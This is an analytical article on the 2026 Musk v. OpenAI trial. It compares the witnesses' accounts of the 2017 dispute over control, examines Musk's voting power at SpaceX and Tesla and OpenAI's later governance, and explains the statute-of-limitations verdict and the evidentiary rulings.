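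Musk's lawyers could also have tried to recall him to deny Brockman's account, but no report mentions that they did. Returning would have exposed him to more questions from Savitt, and his first appearance had gone badly, so his apparent absence shouldn't be treated as an admission.

Savitt asked Musk about another event that August. Zilis wrote in notes entered into evidence that, after the gathering at Musk's "haunted mansion", Musk told her to help form a C-corporation. "That's not my recollection," Musk said.

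Musk also testified, "I don't lose my temper" and "I don't yell at people." According to *Everything You Missed From Elon Musk’s Testimony in the OpenAI Trial*, he was responding to examples of how he had spoken to employees, including a report that he had called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* lists the answer among his most embarrassing because he later raised his voice at OpenAI's lawyer.

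Even if true, Musk's denial contradicts only part of Brockman's story. Brockman did not say that Musk yelled. Someone could refuse an offer and storm around a table without shouting, though it is harder to imagine him doing so without losing his temper.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that jurors heard in the second week that Musk had a hot temper. This may be Brockman's own testimony rather than separate support for it, because he was the main witness that week who had worked with Musk in 2017.

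### Zilis, between the two sides

Zilis testified on 6 May, the day after Brockman finished. She had more ties to Musk than any other witness. She had worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, had four children with him, and had briefly been a plaintiff in the case.

She also had ties to OpenAI, where she met Musk. Brockman had once offered her the job of chief operating officer, but she thought a lab with no products didn't need one and offered instead to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. She later considered Altman a friend and, by Wang's account, joined the board in 2020. In 2023 she voted for the Microsoft deal that Musk calls the theft of the charity.

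Zilis told the jury that the talks in August and September 2017 went on for weeks and covered many ideas for raising money, some of them crazy. The four founders never all agreed on any of them. Musk complained that the others went back on an agreement. He could still reasonably have thought he had a deal with Brockman and Sutskever while Altman was holding out, because they had come close to accepting his terms on 19 September and he had already registered a company for them.

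She called the end of the talks a "weird halfway breakup". The other three accepted the nonprofit as it was but stayed interested in creating a company that could attract investors. Musk may have stayed open to the idea too. According to OpenAI's January post, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that autumn that he might still consider a B-corp with them, but not for six to nine months. A few weeks later, according to the same post, he called it a happy accident that the for-profit had not happened, because it could never have raised enough. Both accounts come from the company he was suing, but they fit her description.

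Zilis gave her most useful answers for OpenAI under questioning by Sarah Eddy. She conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Eddy also asked her about evidence that Brockman and Sutskever had never accepted the conditions Musk set in October 2017. Zilis generally accepted the contents of documents from the time, but offered to "put them in context".

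Zilis's concession about promises is strong evidence because she had passed messages between Musk and the others throughout the talks and had strong personal reasons to help him. Musk could still have received a promise without her knowledge, but he would then have kept it from the adviser who was negotiating for him.

After Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, Zilis asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing" or start to pull away. He told her to stay close. She testified that after she joined the board, she did not discuss her work there with Musk. When she resigned in 2023, she texted a friend that "there is nothing to be done" when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort".

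Brockman said that Zilis made a phone call on the night of the walkout. Confirmation from Zilis would be good indirect evidence that something had gone badly wrong that day, but the reports of her testimony don't mention the call.

### Altman on control that might never end

Altman testified for about four hours on 12 May. He was a defendant and could have lost his job if Musk had won. He said he had no direct equity in OpenAI, though he held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. He had also competed with Musk to become chief executive in 2017. Musk's lawyers spent much of their time attacking his honesty.

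Altman agreed with Brockman on almost everything about control. He said Musk was happy to have a for-profit but wanted most of the equity and total control at the start. According to *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026), Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90 percent and later came down, but never below a majority. A 90 percent stake would have left 10 percent for three founders and every employee. If Altman remembered the figure correctly, Musk had lowered his demand a great deal by September, when the cap table put him at 51 percent.

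Altman accepted that Musk had been "proposing to put in a lot of money" and had a valuable name. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he said he had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever, whose work was not reflected in Musk's proposed split.

He also conceded that Musk had called his control temporary. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman did not believe Musk, and Bloomberg reported that Musk would not sign a contract to that effect. Musk had predicted in his email of 13 September that his control would be temporary, but he made no commitment there that the others could enforce. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told the jury that he thought Musk "wanted to have long-term control" and would have got it under the structure Musk proposed.

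Altman attributed Musk's demand for control partly to Musk trusting only himself to make decisions that looked wrong to others but would turn out to be right. He also said that either Musk or his chief of staff, Sam Teller, had told him that Musk had "long since decided" to work only on companies he controlled, but Altman couldn't remember which of them it was (Lopatto, 2026).

The best support for Altman was an old email shown to the jury. In it he wrote that he desperately wanted things to work with Musk but was worried about control, and did not think "any one person should have control of the world's first AGI". He was open to creative arrangements, such as giving Musk control until the company reached a certain milestone. Zilis had reported a similar offer from Brockman and Sutskever that August. All three founders were therefore willing to let Musk be in charge temporarily, but wanted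 a fixed point at which his control would end.

Altman's most quoted testimony was about a "particularly hair-raising moment" when Musk was asked what would happen if he died. Altman said Musk replied that he hadn't "thought about it a ton", but that maybe control should pass to his children. Bloomberg quoted Altman as saying that his co-founders had asked the question, while Lopatto wrote that Altman asked it himself. OpenAI had already told the story in January.

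Musk's answer sounds like an offhand reply to a question he had not expected, and it would be unfair to call it a plan. Still, the others had good reason to worry. Although his children could not have inherited the job of chief executive, they could have inherited his shares, and under his board proposal the power to fill his four seats could have passed to them with the shares.

Musk's lawyer Molo suggested that Altman wanted to run the company himself, calling him "fixated" on becoming chief executive. Molo showed him the email in which Brockman and Sutskever had asked how AGI related to Altman's political goals, and Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Molo's point is fair, since wanting the top job would have given Altman a reason to oppose giving it to someone else, but it doesn't explain why he was willing to let Musk have control up to a milestone.

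Altman said Musk cut off his quarterly donations after failing to get his way, but Musk's staff had already put the next payment on hold by 20 August, while the founders were still negotiating.

Altman also supported Brockman's complaint about Musk's treatment of researchers. He said Musk did not understand how to run a good research lab and had "demotivated some of our most key researchers", according to Lopatto and Field (2026). He didn't mention Alec Radford in the reported testimony, so his account supports the general complaint more than Brockman's story about Radford.

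### A seat on Tesla's board

After the talks about a new company failed, Musk wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI. Altman testified that Musk saw this as the best path, and the jury saw texts in which Teller tried to interest Altman in the idea. Teller wrote that Musk "remains very open to you joining the Tesla board as part of this." He added that Musk would build a stronger AI team at Tesla however the conversations about OpenAI turned out.

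Altman took the second message as "a lightweight threat" that Tesla would go ahead with or without them. Musk may have been simply stating his plans, as he was entitled to do. But together the texts put Altman in much the same position as Brockman with his free car. Musk was offering him something valuable, and OpenAI would have ended up inside a company Musk ran.

According to Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017, Altman suggested telling Musk that it was "ok" if he wanted to pursue AI at Tesla while the rest of them carried on with OpenAI. Sutskever said in the same conversation that he didn't want Tesla to be their only strategy.

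Molo accused Altman of lying about the merger. In his sworn pretrial deposition, Altman had said he wasn't sure whether Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. When Altman asked to see the earlier part of the transcript for context, Molo refused. The inconsistency is a reason to be careful with Altman's memory, but it does little to weaken the merger story, because Musk's email of 31 January 2018 and Teller's texts both support it.

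Eddy questioned Zilis to show that Musk was also considering hiring several OpenAI employees for Tesla. By hiring them, he could get some of what he wanted from a merger without needing anyone's vote.

### Sutskever, the other eyewitness

Sutskever matters most for the August meeting because, by Brockman's account, he attended it. He testified for about an hour on 11 May, a week after Brockman began testifying.

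Sutskever had a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* put his stake at about $7 billion. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

But he was no longer close to the defendants. He had helped remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, had written a memo criticizing Brockman as well, and had left in 2024 to start a competing AI lab. He said in the deposition that he had not spoken to Brockman for about 15 months and had never discussed the lawsuit with him. The two are therefore unlikely to have coordinated their accounts of 2017 where those accounts agree.

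The witnesses agreed on the main points about control. Sutskever said he was uncomfortable with how much of the company Musk wanted, and that Musk gave no guarantee that his control of the board would shrink. Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me," he said, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

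Sutskever's explanation differed from Brockman's. He found the demand aggressive because Musk had many other obligations, at companies much larger than OpenAI. Zilis had passed on the same worry in August 2017. In the reported testimony, Sutskever did not repeat the argument about an AGI dictatorship, although he had sent Musk the email containing it.

He also disliked the Tesla plan for a more personal reason, saying that being absorbed into another company would "kill a dream" because people who start a company want to see it flourish. His account also supported OpenAI's defense on the nonprofit. According to WIRED, he said that Musk had never negotiated any special promises when he donated, and that becoming a for-profit was the consensus way to pay for a bigger computer.

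No report describes Sutskever confirming the walkout, Brockman's fear or the $80 billion. The published excerpts of his deposition don't help either, because they deal almost entirely with Altman's removal in 2023. If he had described Musk storming around a table, or denied it, reporters would almost certainly have led with that, so the lawyers probably never asked.

Both sides had reason not to ask Sutskever about the scene. Musk's lawyers had called him as their own witness and would not have wanted him to repeat the most damaging anecdote of the trial. OpenAI's lawyers had already put Brockman's version before the jury, and a different recollection from Sutskever would have undermined it. Their caution is understandable, but it left Brockman as the only person to describe the scene, even though Sutskever had also witnessed it and was in the same courtroom.

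### How the accounts compare

The table covers only the four witnesses' testimony, not what they wrote in 2017. "Not addressed" means the main reports record no answer on the point. Many of Zilis's entries are marked this way, but her 2017 messages support several of the claims.

| Brockman's claim | Musk | Zilis | Altman | Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk was in favor of a for-profit in 2017 | Confirmed | Not addressed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
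| Musk wanted most of the equity | Confirmed | Not addressed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Musk wanted control at the start | Confirmed | Not addressed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Musk gave no guarantee that his control would end | Disputed | Not addressed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The others refused because no one person should control AGI | Disputed | Not addressed | Confirmed | Not addressed |
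| Musk wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI | Not addressed | Not addressed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Brockman knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit | Disputed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Musk stormed out of the August meeting and frightened Brockman | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

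## How control of OpenAI and of Musk's companies turned out

In September 2017 Musk predicted his control of the proposed for-profit would "change quickly". Brockman and Sutskever predicted he would hold on to it. The four never formed that company, so nobody can test either prediction directly. But in the nine years since, Musk has been able to keep or give up control of other companies, and OpenAI has been able to try something closer to the shared control that Brockman and Sutskever preferred.

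People's later actions are better evidence about the predictions than about anyone's honesty in 2017. If Musk kept control of his other companies, Brockman and Sutskever's worry was reasonable, but Musk wasn't necessarily lying to them, since he may have changed his mind.

### Selling shares without losing votes

SpaceX is the closest comparison because Musk's AI company, xAI, has been part of it since 2 February 2026. SpaceX was still planning its public share sale during the trial. It held the sale on 12 June and raised $85.7 billion, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). Musk had told the jury that new shareholders would dilute his position at OpenAI, so a sale this large should show how much new shareholders dilute his position in practice.

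SpaceX's sale of shares to investors hardly reduced Musk's control of the company. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX expected his share of the votes to fall from 85.1 percent to 84.4 percent. Those figures include options he had not yet exercised, and without them he would have about 82.4 percent. At the end of June he held 48.4 percent of the shares, much less than his share of the votes.

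The gap exists because SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Public investors get Class A shares, which have one vote each. Musk owns more than nine-tenths of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. When SpaceX sells new Class A shares, his share of the company's value shrinks much faster than his share of the votes. SpaceX's charter allows about 36 billion Class A shares, and the company expected to have only about 7.4 billion in circulation after the sale. If it issued all the rest to other people and Musk sold nothing, he would still have about 57 percent of the votes.

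Class B shareholders also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up. On a board of seven, that gives Musk four seats, the number he asked for at OpenAI in 2017. The two arrangements differ only when the board grows.

| Directors on the board | Musk's seats under his 2017 OpenAI proposal | Seats that Class B shareholders fill at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 7 |
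| 16 | 4 | 9 |

Musk can also fill the remaining board seats at SpaceX, because both classes of shares vote on those together and he has most of the combined votes. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which shareholders complained that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

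His family could keep this power after his death. Class B shares normally turn into Class A shares when the owner sells them or gives them away, but SpaceX makes exceptions for transfers to family members and for some estate planning. Founders often include such exceptions for tax reasons. Still, his heirs could end up controlling a company that builds advanced AI, and Altman had called that prospect "hair-raising" at OpenAI.

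Musk already had this kind of control over SpaceX when he was negotiating with Brockman and Sutskever in 2017. In 2016 SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission that his trust held about 54 percent of its stock and 78 percent of the votes. Since then his share of the stock has fallen while his share of the votes has risen. He therefore knew during the negotiations that a founder could sell shares without giving up control. Brockman and Sutskever were right not to rely on dilution to protect them.

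In Musk's favor, he does not seem to have asked OpenAI for the SpaceX arrangement. His email of 13 September 2017 described a board on which his share of the seats would eventually fall to a quarter, and SpaceX's charter has no such provision. He may have been offering the founders more than he has ever offered SpaceX's shareholders, but the founders had no guarantee that he would deliver it.

### A million people on Mars

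In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion Class B shares that he can earn only if the company establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Reuters reported the award as 200 million shares, the number before SpaceX's five-for-one stock split.

The shares come in 15 blocks, and each block also has a financial target. SpaceX must reach a market value of $500 billion for the first block and $7.5 trillion for the last. Its value passed $2 trillion after the June sale, enough on paper for the first four blocks, before falling back. But Musk earns none of the billion shares until the colony exists.

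The award shows that Musk connects owning shares with building a city on Mars, as Brockman testified. But Brockman said Musk wanted OpenAI shares to pay for the city, while at SpaceX the city has to exist before Musk earns the shares, so selling them can't pay for building it. Musk had also presented his plans for a Mars city in public in 2016, so Mars would have been an obvious choice for anyone at OpenAI who wanted to invent a reason for him to demand more equity. The award is therefore weak evidence about whether he mentioned $80 billion in 2017.

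It is better evidence about control, because Musk can vote the billion shares now, even if he never earns them. They carry ten billion votes, nearly as many as all the other shareholders have combined. But he would still control SpaceX without them, with about 79 percent of the votes.

A smaller award suggests that he valued extra votes anyway. xAI had promised him shares for increasing its value, and under that deal he had already received about 25 million Class A shares in SpaceX. On 23 March 2026 SpaceX canceled the whole award, including the shares he had received, and replaced it with about 302 million Class B shares. He can keep these only if SpaceX reaches further valuation targets and builds enormous data centers in space. Musk exchanged shares he had already earned for a larger number that he might never get to keep, but he could immediately cast about three billion votes with the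 new ones. He may have had tax or accounting reasons for the swap, but one wouldn't expect it from a founder who is content to let his control fade.

### Tesla, where Musk can lose a vote

Tesla is the best evidence for Musk's prediction, because his stake did shrink as the company grew. He told the jury that he held about 15 percent, but his share soon rose because he used an old stock option to acquire another 286 million shares. By 16 June he had 19.9 percent of the votes, according to his *Schedule 13G* (2026), a form that large shareholders file.

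Musk is still far from a majority at Tesla, so other shareholders can outvote him. In 2025 Tesla awarded him about 424 million shares that he has yet to earn, and its corporate secretary must vote them in proportion to everyone else's votes. If the other votes split 60 to 40, the award shares do too, so they don't change the result. SpaceX lets Musk vote his unearned shares however he likes.

Musk's 2025 pay award could raise his stake in Tesla to about 25 percent. Outlook Business reported in *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package* that about 75 percent of the votes cast by shareholders supported the award, although Norway's sovereign wealth fund and two firms that advise investors on voting opposed it.

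In a January 2024 post quoted in Carlist's *Elon Musk Seeks 25% Voting Control of Tesla*, Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes, which would be "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned." In his September 2017 email, he had called 25 percent his "min comfort level". It counts in his favor that he named the same figure more than six years apart and both times accepted that other people could outvote him.

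But in the 2024 post Musk also wrote that he would rather build products outside Tesla if he didn't get his 25 percent. He had made a similar threat in 2017, when he told the founders he could start another AI company the next day, and by 2024 he had started one.

Musk might also have regained a majority by combining Tesla with SpaceX, which could have given him 56 percent of the votes in the merged company (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*). The talks collapsed in December 2026 because special committees at the two companies could not agree on valuation and other terms, according to Betz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*. Tesla's shares then fell by more than 10 percent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*).

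Musk runs both companies and has enough votes to replace the whole board of one of them, but he still couldn't simply impose the merger, which failed. A special committee usually consists of directors with no personal stake in a deal, appointed to protect the other shareholders. Musk's proposed OpenAI board could also have used one, but he would still have chosen most of the directors available to serve on it.

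### The $97.4 billion offer

Musk also tried to buy control of OpenAI. In February 2025 he led a group of investors, including xAI, that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which included its control of the for-profit. Altman publicly replied by offering to buy Twitter, which Musk owned, for $9.74 billion. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected Musk's offer.

The offer looks like a second attempt to gain the control Musk wanted in 2017, but he may also have wanted to hinder OpenAI's plan at the time to end the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI would have had to compensate the nonprofit fairly, and a high outside bid would make that more expensive. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI preserved the charity's mission and stopped trying to sell its assets, which suggests that he cared at least as much about blocking the plan as about gaining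 control.

OpenAI called the offer a sham in its counterclaims. A sham offer is poor evidence that Musk still wanted to control OpenAI, so the company can't easily argue both. If Musk meant the offer, he was proposing to move control from a charity to a group of private investors that included his own AI company. That would be hard to reconcile with his later claim that the others had stolen a charity, unless he planned to keep OpenAI's work under charitable control, which the offer alone didn't guarantee.

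### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the OpenAI nonprofit's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Under Musk's 2017 proposal, three founders could not have outvoted him in this way while the board had seven members.

The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

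In 2017 Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their power lay in being able to leave, and they had doubted that this power would last. The events of 2023 showed he was right that a threat to leave could be powerful, at least when almost everyone made it together. But the employees used it to reinstate a chief executive whom the board had removed, so it did nothing to limit his power. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

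Brockman sided with Altman when the directors dismissed him. They had removed Brockman as chair of the board the same day, and Brockman resigned from the company within hours. His support for Altman is awkward given his testimony that nobody should have absolute control, because this was the one case where OpenAI's directors overruled the chief executive. Brockman could fairly reply that supporting a board's right to dismiss someone doesn't mean agreeing with every dismissal. But he benefited from a campaign that drove out most of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

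A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the episode concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which does not establish that he had been honest. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility at the trial with testimony from Sutskever; Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer; and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him. Bloomberg Law reported that former directors faulted his honesty and integrity.

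In a 2023 memo to the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed in his 2025 deposition that this had been his view. But he had relied heavily on what Murati told him, and he said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. At trial, Altman responded to attacks on his character by saying he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

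These accusations bear on whether shared control works, though not on whether Altman was right about Musk in 2017. Directors can overrule a chief executive only if they know what he is doing. If he misleads them, he can have much more power than his single vote gives him. This matters more when he has outside investments, because directors can't protect OpenAI from a conflict of interest they don't know about. Axios reported that Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently.

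### Who can dismiss Altman now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit into a B-corp called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the equity and Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Regardless of the size of its stake, the nonprofit has a special right to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time.

A majority of the company's board can dismiss Altman, and the nonprofit's board can replace directors who refuse to. The nonprofit's safety committee can also stop the company from releasing a model. Altman sits on both boards but doesn't choose a majority of either.

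Critics can object that the founders refused to let one man control OpenAI and ended up with another, Sam Altman, in charge. OpenAI says publicly that the nonprofit controls the company, which is a good answer on paper. The directors can fire Altman, while nobody at SpaceX can fire Musk. Altman also has no special shares to leave to his children.

The nonprofit's oversight of the company is weaker in practice than on paper. When OpenAI adopted the new structure, almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so one board was unlikely to correct the other's mistakes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene if the nonprofit neglects its mission, but they don't supervise a chief executive day to day.

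The nonprofit's directors also choose their own successors, so a chief executive who stays on good terms with them may never face a serious challenge. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023. He had been waiting for a time when most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

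## What the court decided and what it left undecided

Nine jurors rejected Musk's lawsuit on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they unanimously found he had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity or what had happened between the founders in 2017.

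### Two questions out of eight

The verdict form had eight questions, but the jurors needed to answer only two, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They checked "YES" on Question 1, whether Musk had sued too late for breach of charitable trust, and on Question 3, whether he had sued too late for unjust enrichment. With two yes answers, the jurors were to skip the rest of the form, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The skipped questions included what each defendant had done and whether Microsoft had helped.

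Each claim had its own cut-off date, counted back from the day Musk sued. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* listed the dates while the jury was waiting to deliberate.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cut-off date | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit | Three years | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI's for-profit | Two years | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
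| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 | Not answered |

A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before the cut-off date that he could bring it. The jurors could therefore find a claim too late because a reasonably careful donor would have realized sooner that he could sue, even if they believed Musk about when he felt betrayed.

Some legal coverage made the verdict sound broader than it was. The jury never reached the question of whether the defendants breached Musk's charitable trust, though MLex wrote that it had found they "did not breach" it. FindLaw wrote that the jury had concluded Musk was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors may have decided only that he should have been aware of a possible claim, and OpenAI's nonprofit still exists.

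Musk's argument that he sued in time depended on OpenAI's 2023 deal with Microsoft. He said the 2019 and 2021 deals had not worried him because they capped Microsoft's return. He learned the 2023 deal's proposed terms in late 2022 and decided that it amounted to stealing the charity. His lawyer, Molo, called that deal a "horse of a different color". Musk's stated discovery date was only a few months after the cut-off for unjust enrichment, so that claim would have been too late if he had made the discovery a few months earlier.

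The defendants had good evidence that Musk knew enough earlier. In September 2020 he tweeted that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI, and Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, ended his closing argument by asking jurors to "remember the tweet". Jurors also saw documents showing that Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary and considered investing in it. He declined but said he was "supportive in spirit", Wang reported, which helps Musk a little because it suggests he did not yet see the subsidiary as a betrayal. The tweet is much harder for him to explain, because someone who believes a company has captured his charity has an obvious reason to look into it.

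### Why the jurors did not need to believe Brockman

None of this evidence depended on Brockman's memory of 2017. Musk wrote the tweet himself, so a juror could have decided that he sued too late even if they thought Brockman had invented the walkout and the $80 billion. A juror who believed all of Brockman's testimony could still have thought Musk sued in time, because Musk's demands in 2017 do not show when he learned what the others did after he left.

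Brockman's testimony that he never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit is more relevant to the question of timing. If Musk knew in 2017 that the others had made no commitment, he had more reason to watch what they did next. But OpenAI did not create its for-profit until 2019, so there was no conversion to sue over in 2017. The jurors had also heard Zilis testify that she knew of no such promise.

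The jurors had heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days and could look through hundreds of documents. They gave no reasons, but their speed suggests that they went straight to the dates. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) said of the founders' history and Brockman's journal that "none of it mattered". That is true of the questions the jurors answered, but some of them may still have been influenced by what they thought of Musk or Brockman.

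Even if Musk had sued in time, the jurors might not have had to decide whether Brockman's most dramatic stories were true. They would first have considered whether Musk gave his money for a specific purpose, and could have ruled for OpenAI by finding that he gave it for general use. His demand for control was relevant to that question, but he had already admitted asking for most of the shares and four of the seven board seats.

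Brockman's testimony might have mattered more to OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, under which a court can refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI based that defense on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. Brockman's testimony about Tesla was more useful for that defense than his testimony about Mars.

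A claim filed too late fails regardless of its merits, so the verdict is not evidence for or against Brockman's account of 2017.

### Brockman in the closing arguments

The lawyers had made their closing arguments on 14 May, and spent much of them telling jurors whom to believe. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 12* described Brockman as Molo's "poster boy" for how OpenAI's insiders had profited. Molo reminded the jury that Brockman had never paid the $100,000 he promised to the nonprofit, and repeatedly said that Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion. This argument was about what Brockman had gained, and did not depend on whether Musk had once stormed around a table.

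Molo also answered Brockman's point that the nonprofit was now extremely rich. He said a bank robber who takes a million dollars can't defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The comparison is weak because the bank's money was there before the robber came, while most of OpenAI's value appeared after it began taking money from investors. Molo made a stronger point when he asked how much more the nonprofit might have had if insiders had taken less.

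But Molo mainly targeted Altman, telling the jury that the defendants "cannot win" if it didn't believe Altman. Molo was wrong, because they won on a question that did not depend on Altman's honesty.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, relied more on the 2017 talks. Molo's side had described three founders scheming to steal a charity. Eddy said the three had rejected Musk's terms because they wanted to stop him from getting "absolute control" over AGI, the same reason Brockman had given on the stand. The Free Press Journal reported that she also brought up the discussion of Musk's children inheriting influence over the company, though that account came from Altman's testimony.

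Eddy told jurors that Musk was "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". She was mostly right about the conditions he says he attached to his gifts. But she exaggerated, since the nonprofit's founding certificate did rule out private gain, and Zilis testified that the founders never discussed replacing the nonprofit with a for-profit corporation. Eddy had a better legal argument when she said that a donor's specific purposes "cannot just be in his head" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Closing Arguments in High-Stakes OpenAI Trial Focus on Reputation, Character*), because a charity can't follow a condition that nobody has told it about.

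The fullest reports of the closing arguments do not mention the $80 billion or the walkout. If Eddy left them out, it was probably because only Brockman had told either story at the trial, and she was asking jurors to trust the side with documents and several witnesses.

Savitt, OpenAI's other lead lawyer, pointed out that Altman and Brockman were in court while Musk was "in parts unknown". Musk had gone to China with President Donald Trump. *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that the lawyers could technically have called him back on short notice.

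### What the jury did not hear

The jurors never saw the text in which Musk told Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers disclosed it in a court filing on Sunday 3 May, the day before Brockman took the stand.

Reports disagree about the exchange. The Next Web reported that Brockman suggested Musk drop his claims against the individuals, and that Musk's reply ended, "If you insist, so it will be." According to Mahoning Matters' *Elon Musk threatens to make Sam Altman to most hated man*, Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk's reply ended with "so be it". The replies differ only in wording, but the offers differ in substance, because dropping only the claims against individuals would have protected Brockman and Altman but left OpenAI as a defendant.

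American courts usually don't let juries hear about settlement talks, because people would negotiate less openly if their opponents could quote them at trial. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars either side from using such talks to prove or disprove a disputed claim. But a judge may admit them for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

OpenAI's lawyers seem to have been aiming for that exception when they argued that the text helped to prove "motive and bias", and that Musk was suing "to attack a competitor and its principals". The Next Web reported that Gonzalez Rogers ruled the settlement messages inadmissible. She had also objected that OpenAI should have raised the text while Musk was testifying. Her objection was reasonable, because a witness accused of bias should get a chance to explain himself. Musk sent the text around 25 April and testified from 28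 to 30 April, so OpenAI's lawyers had time to ask permission to use it.

The jury would have learned very little about 2017 from the text. It shows Musk threatening Brockman after failing to get a deal, which resembles Brockman's description of the August meeting. But the two events were almost nine years apart, and courts generally don't let lawyers use a person's later conduct to argue that he did something similar earlier. Musk may also have been predicting how the public would react to Brockman's journal, which his lawyers were about to read aloud.

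Gonzalez Rogers also excluded evidence that would have helped Altman. In a pretrial order of 25 March, she allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about an event, probably Altman's dismissal in 2023, but not that a prominent law firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She wrote that describing the investigation would require a "mini-trial" about it.

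She also barred testimony about AI causing human extinction, but jurors heard about it anyway. Musk told them, "We don't want to have a Terminator outcome," Luciano-Adams reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. His testimony supported Musk's worries about OpenAI, but it also made the other founders' refusal to put Musk in charge look more sensible.

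### The judge's decision and Musk's appeal

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict as the court's own decision the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She could have rejected it, but said, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," and added that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Her decision removed the need for the planned second phase of the trial, in which she would have decided without a jury what the defendants owed and whether Altman and Brockman should lose their posts.

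Law360 reported that the judge would also rule in writing. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, but she needed only to find when Musk knew or should have known about these claims to dismiss them. In her reported remarks on the day of the verdict, she neither endorsed nor criticized Brockman's account of 2017.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote of Altman and Brockman, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that the jury had not cleared them, but it also had not found that they stole anything, so whether they did remained undecided.

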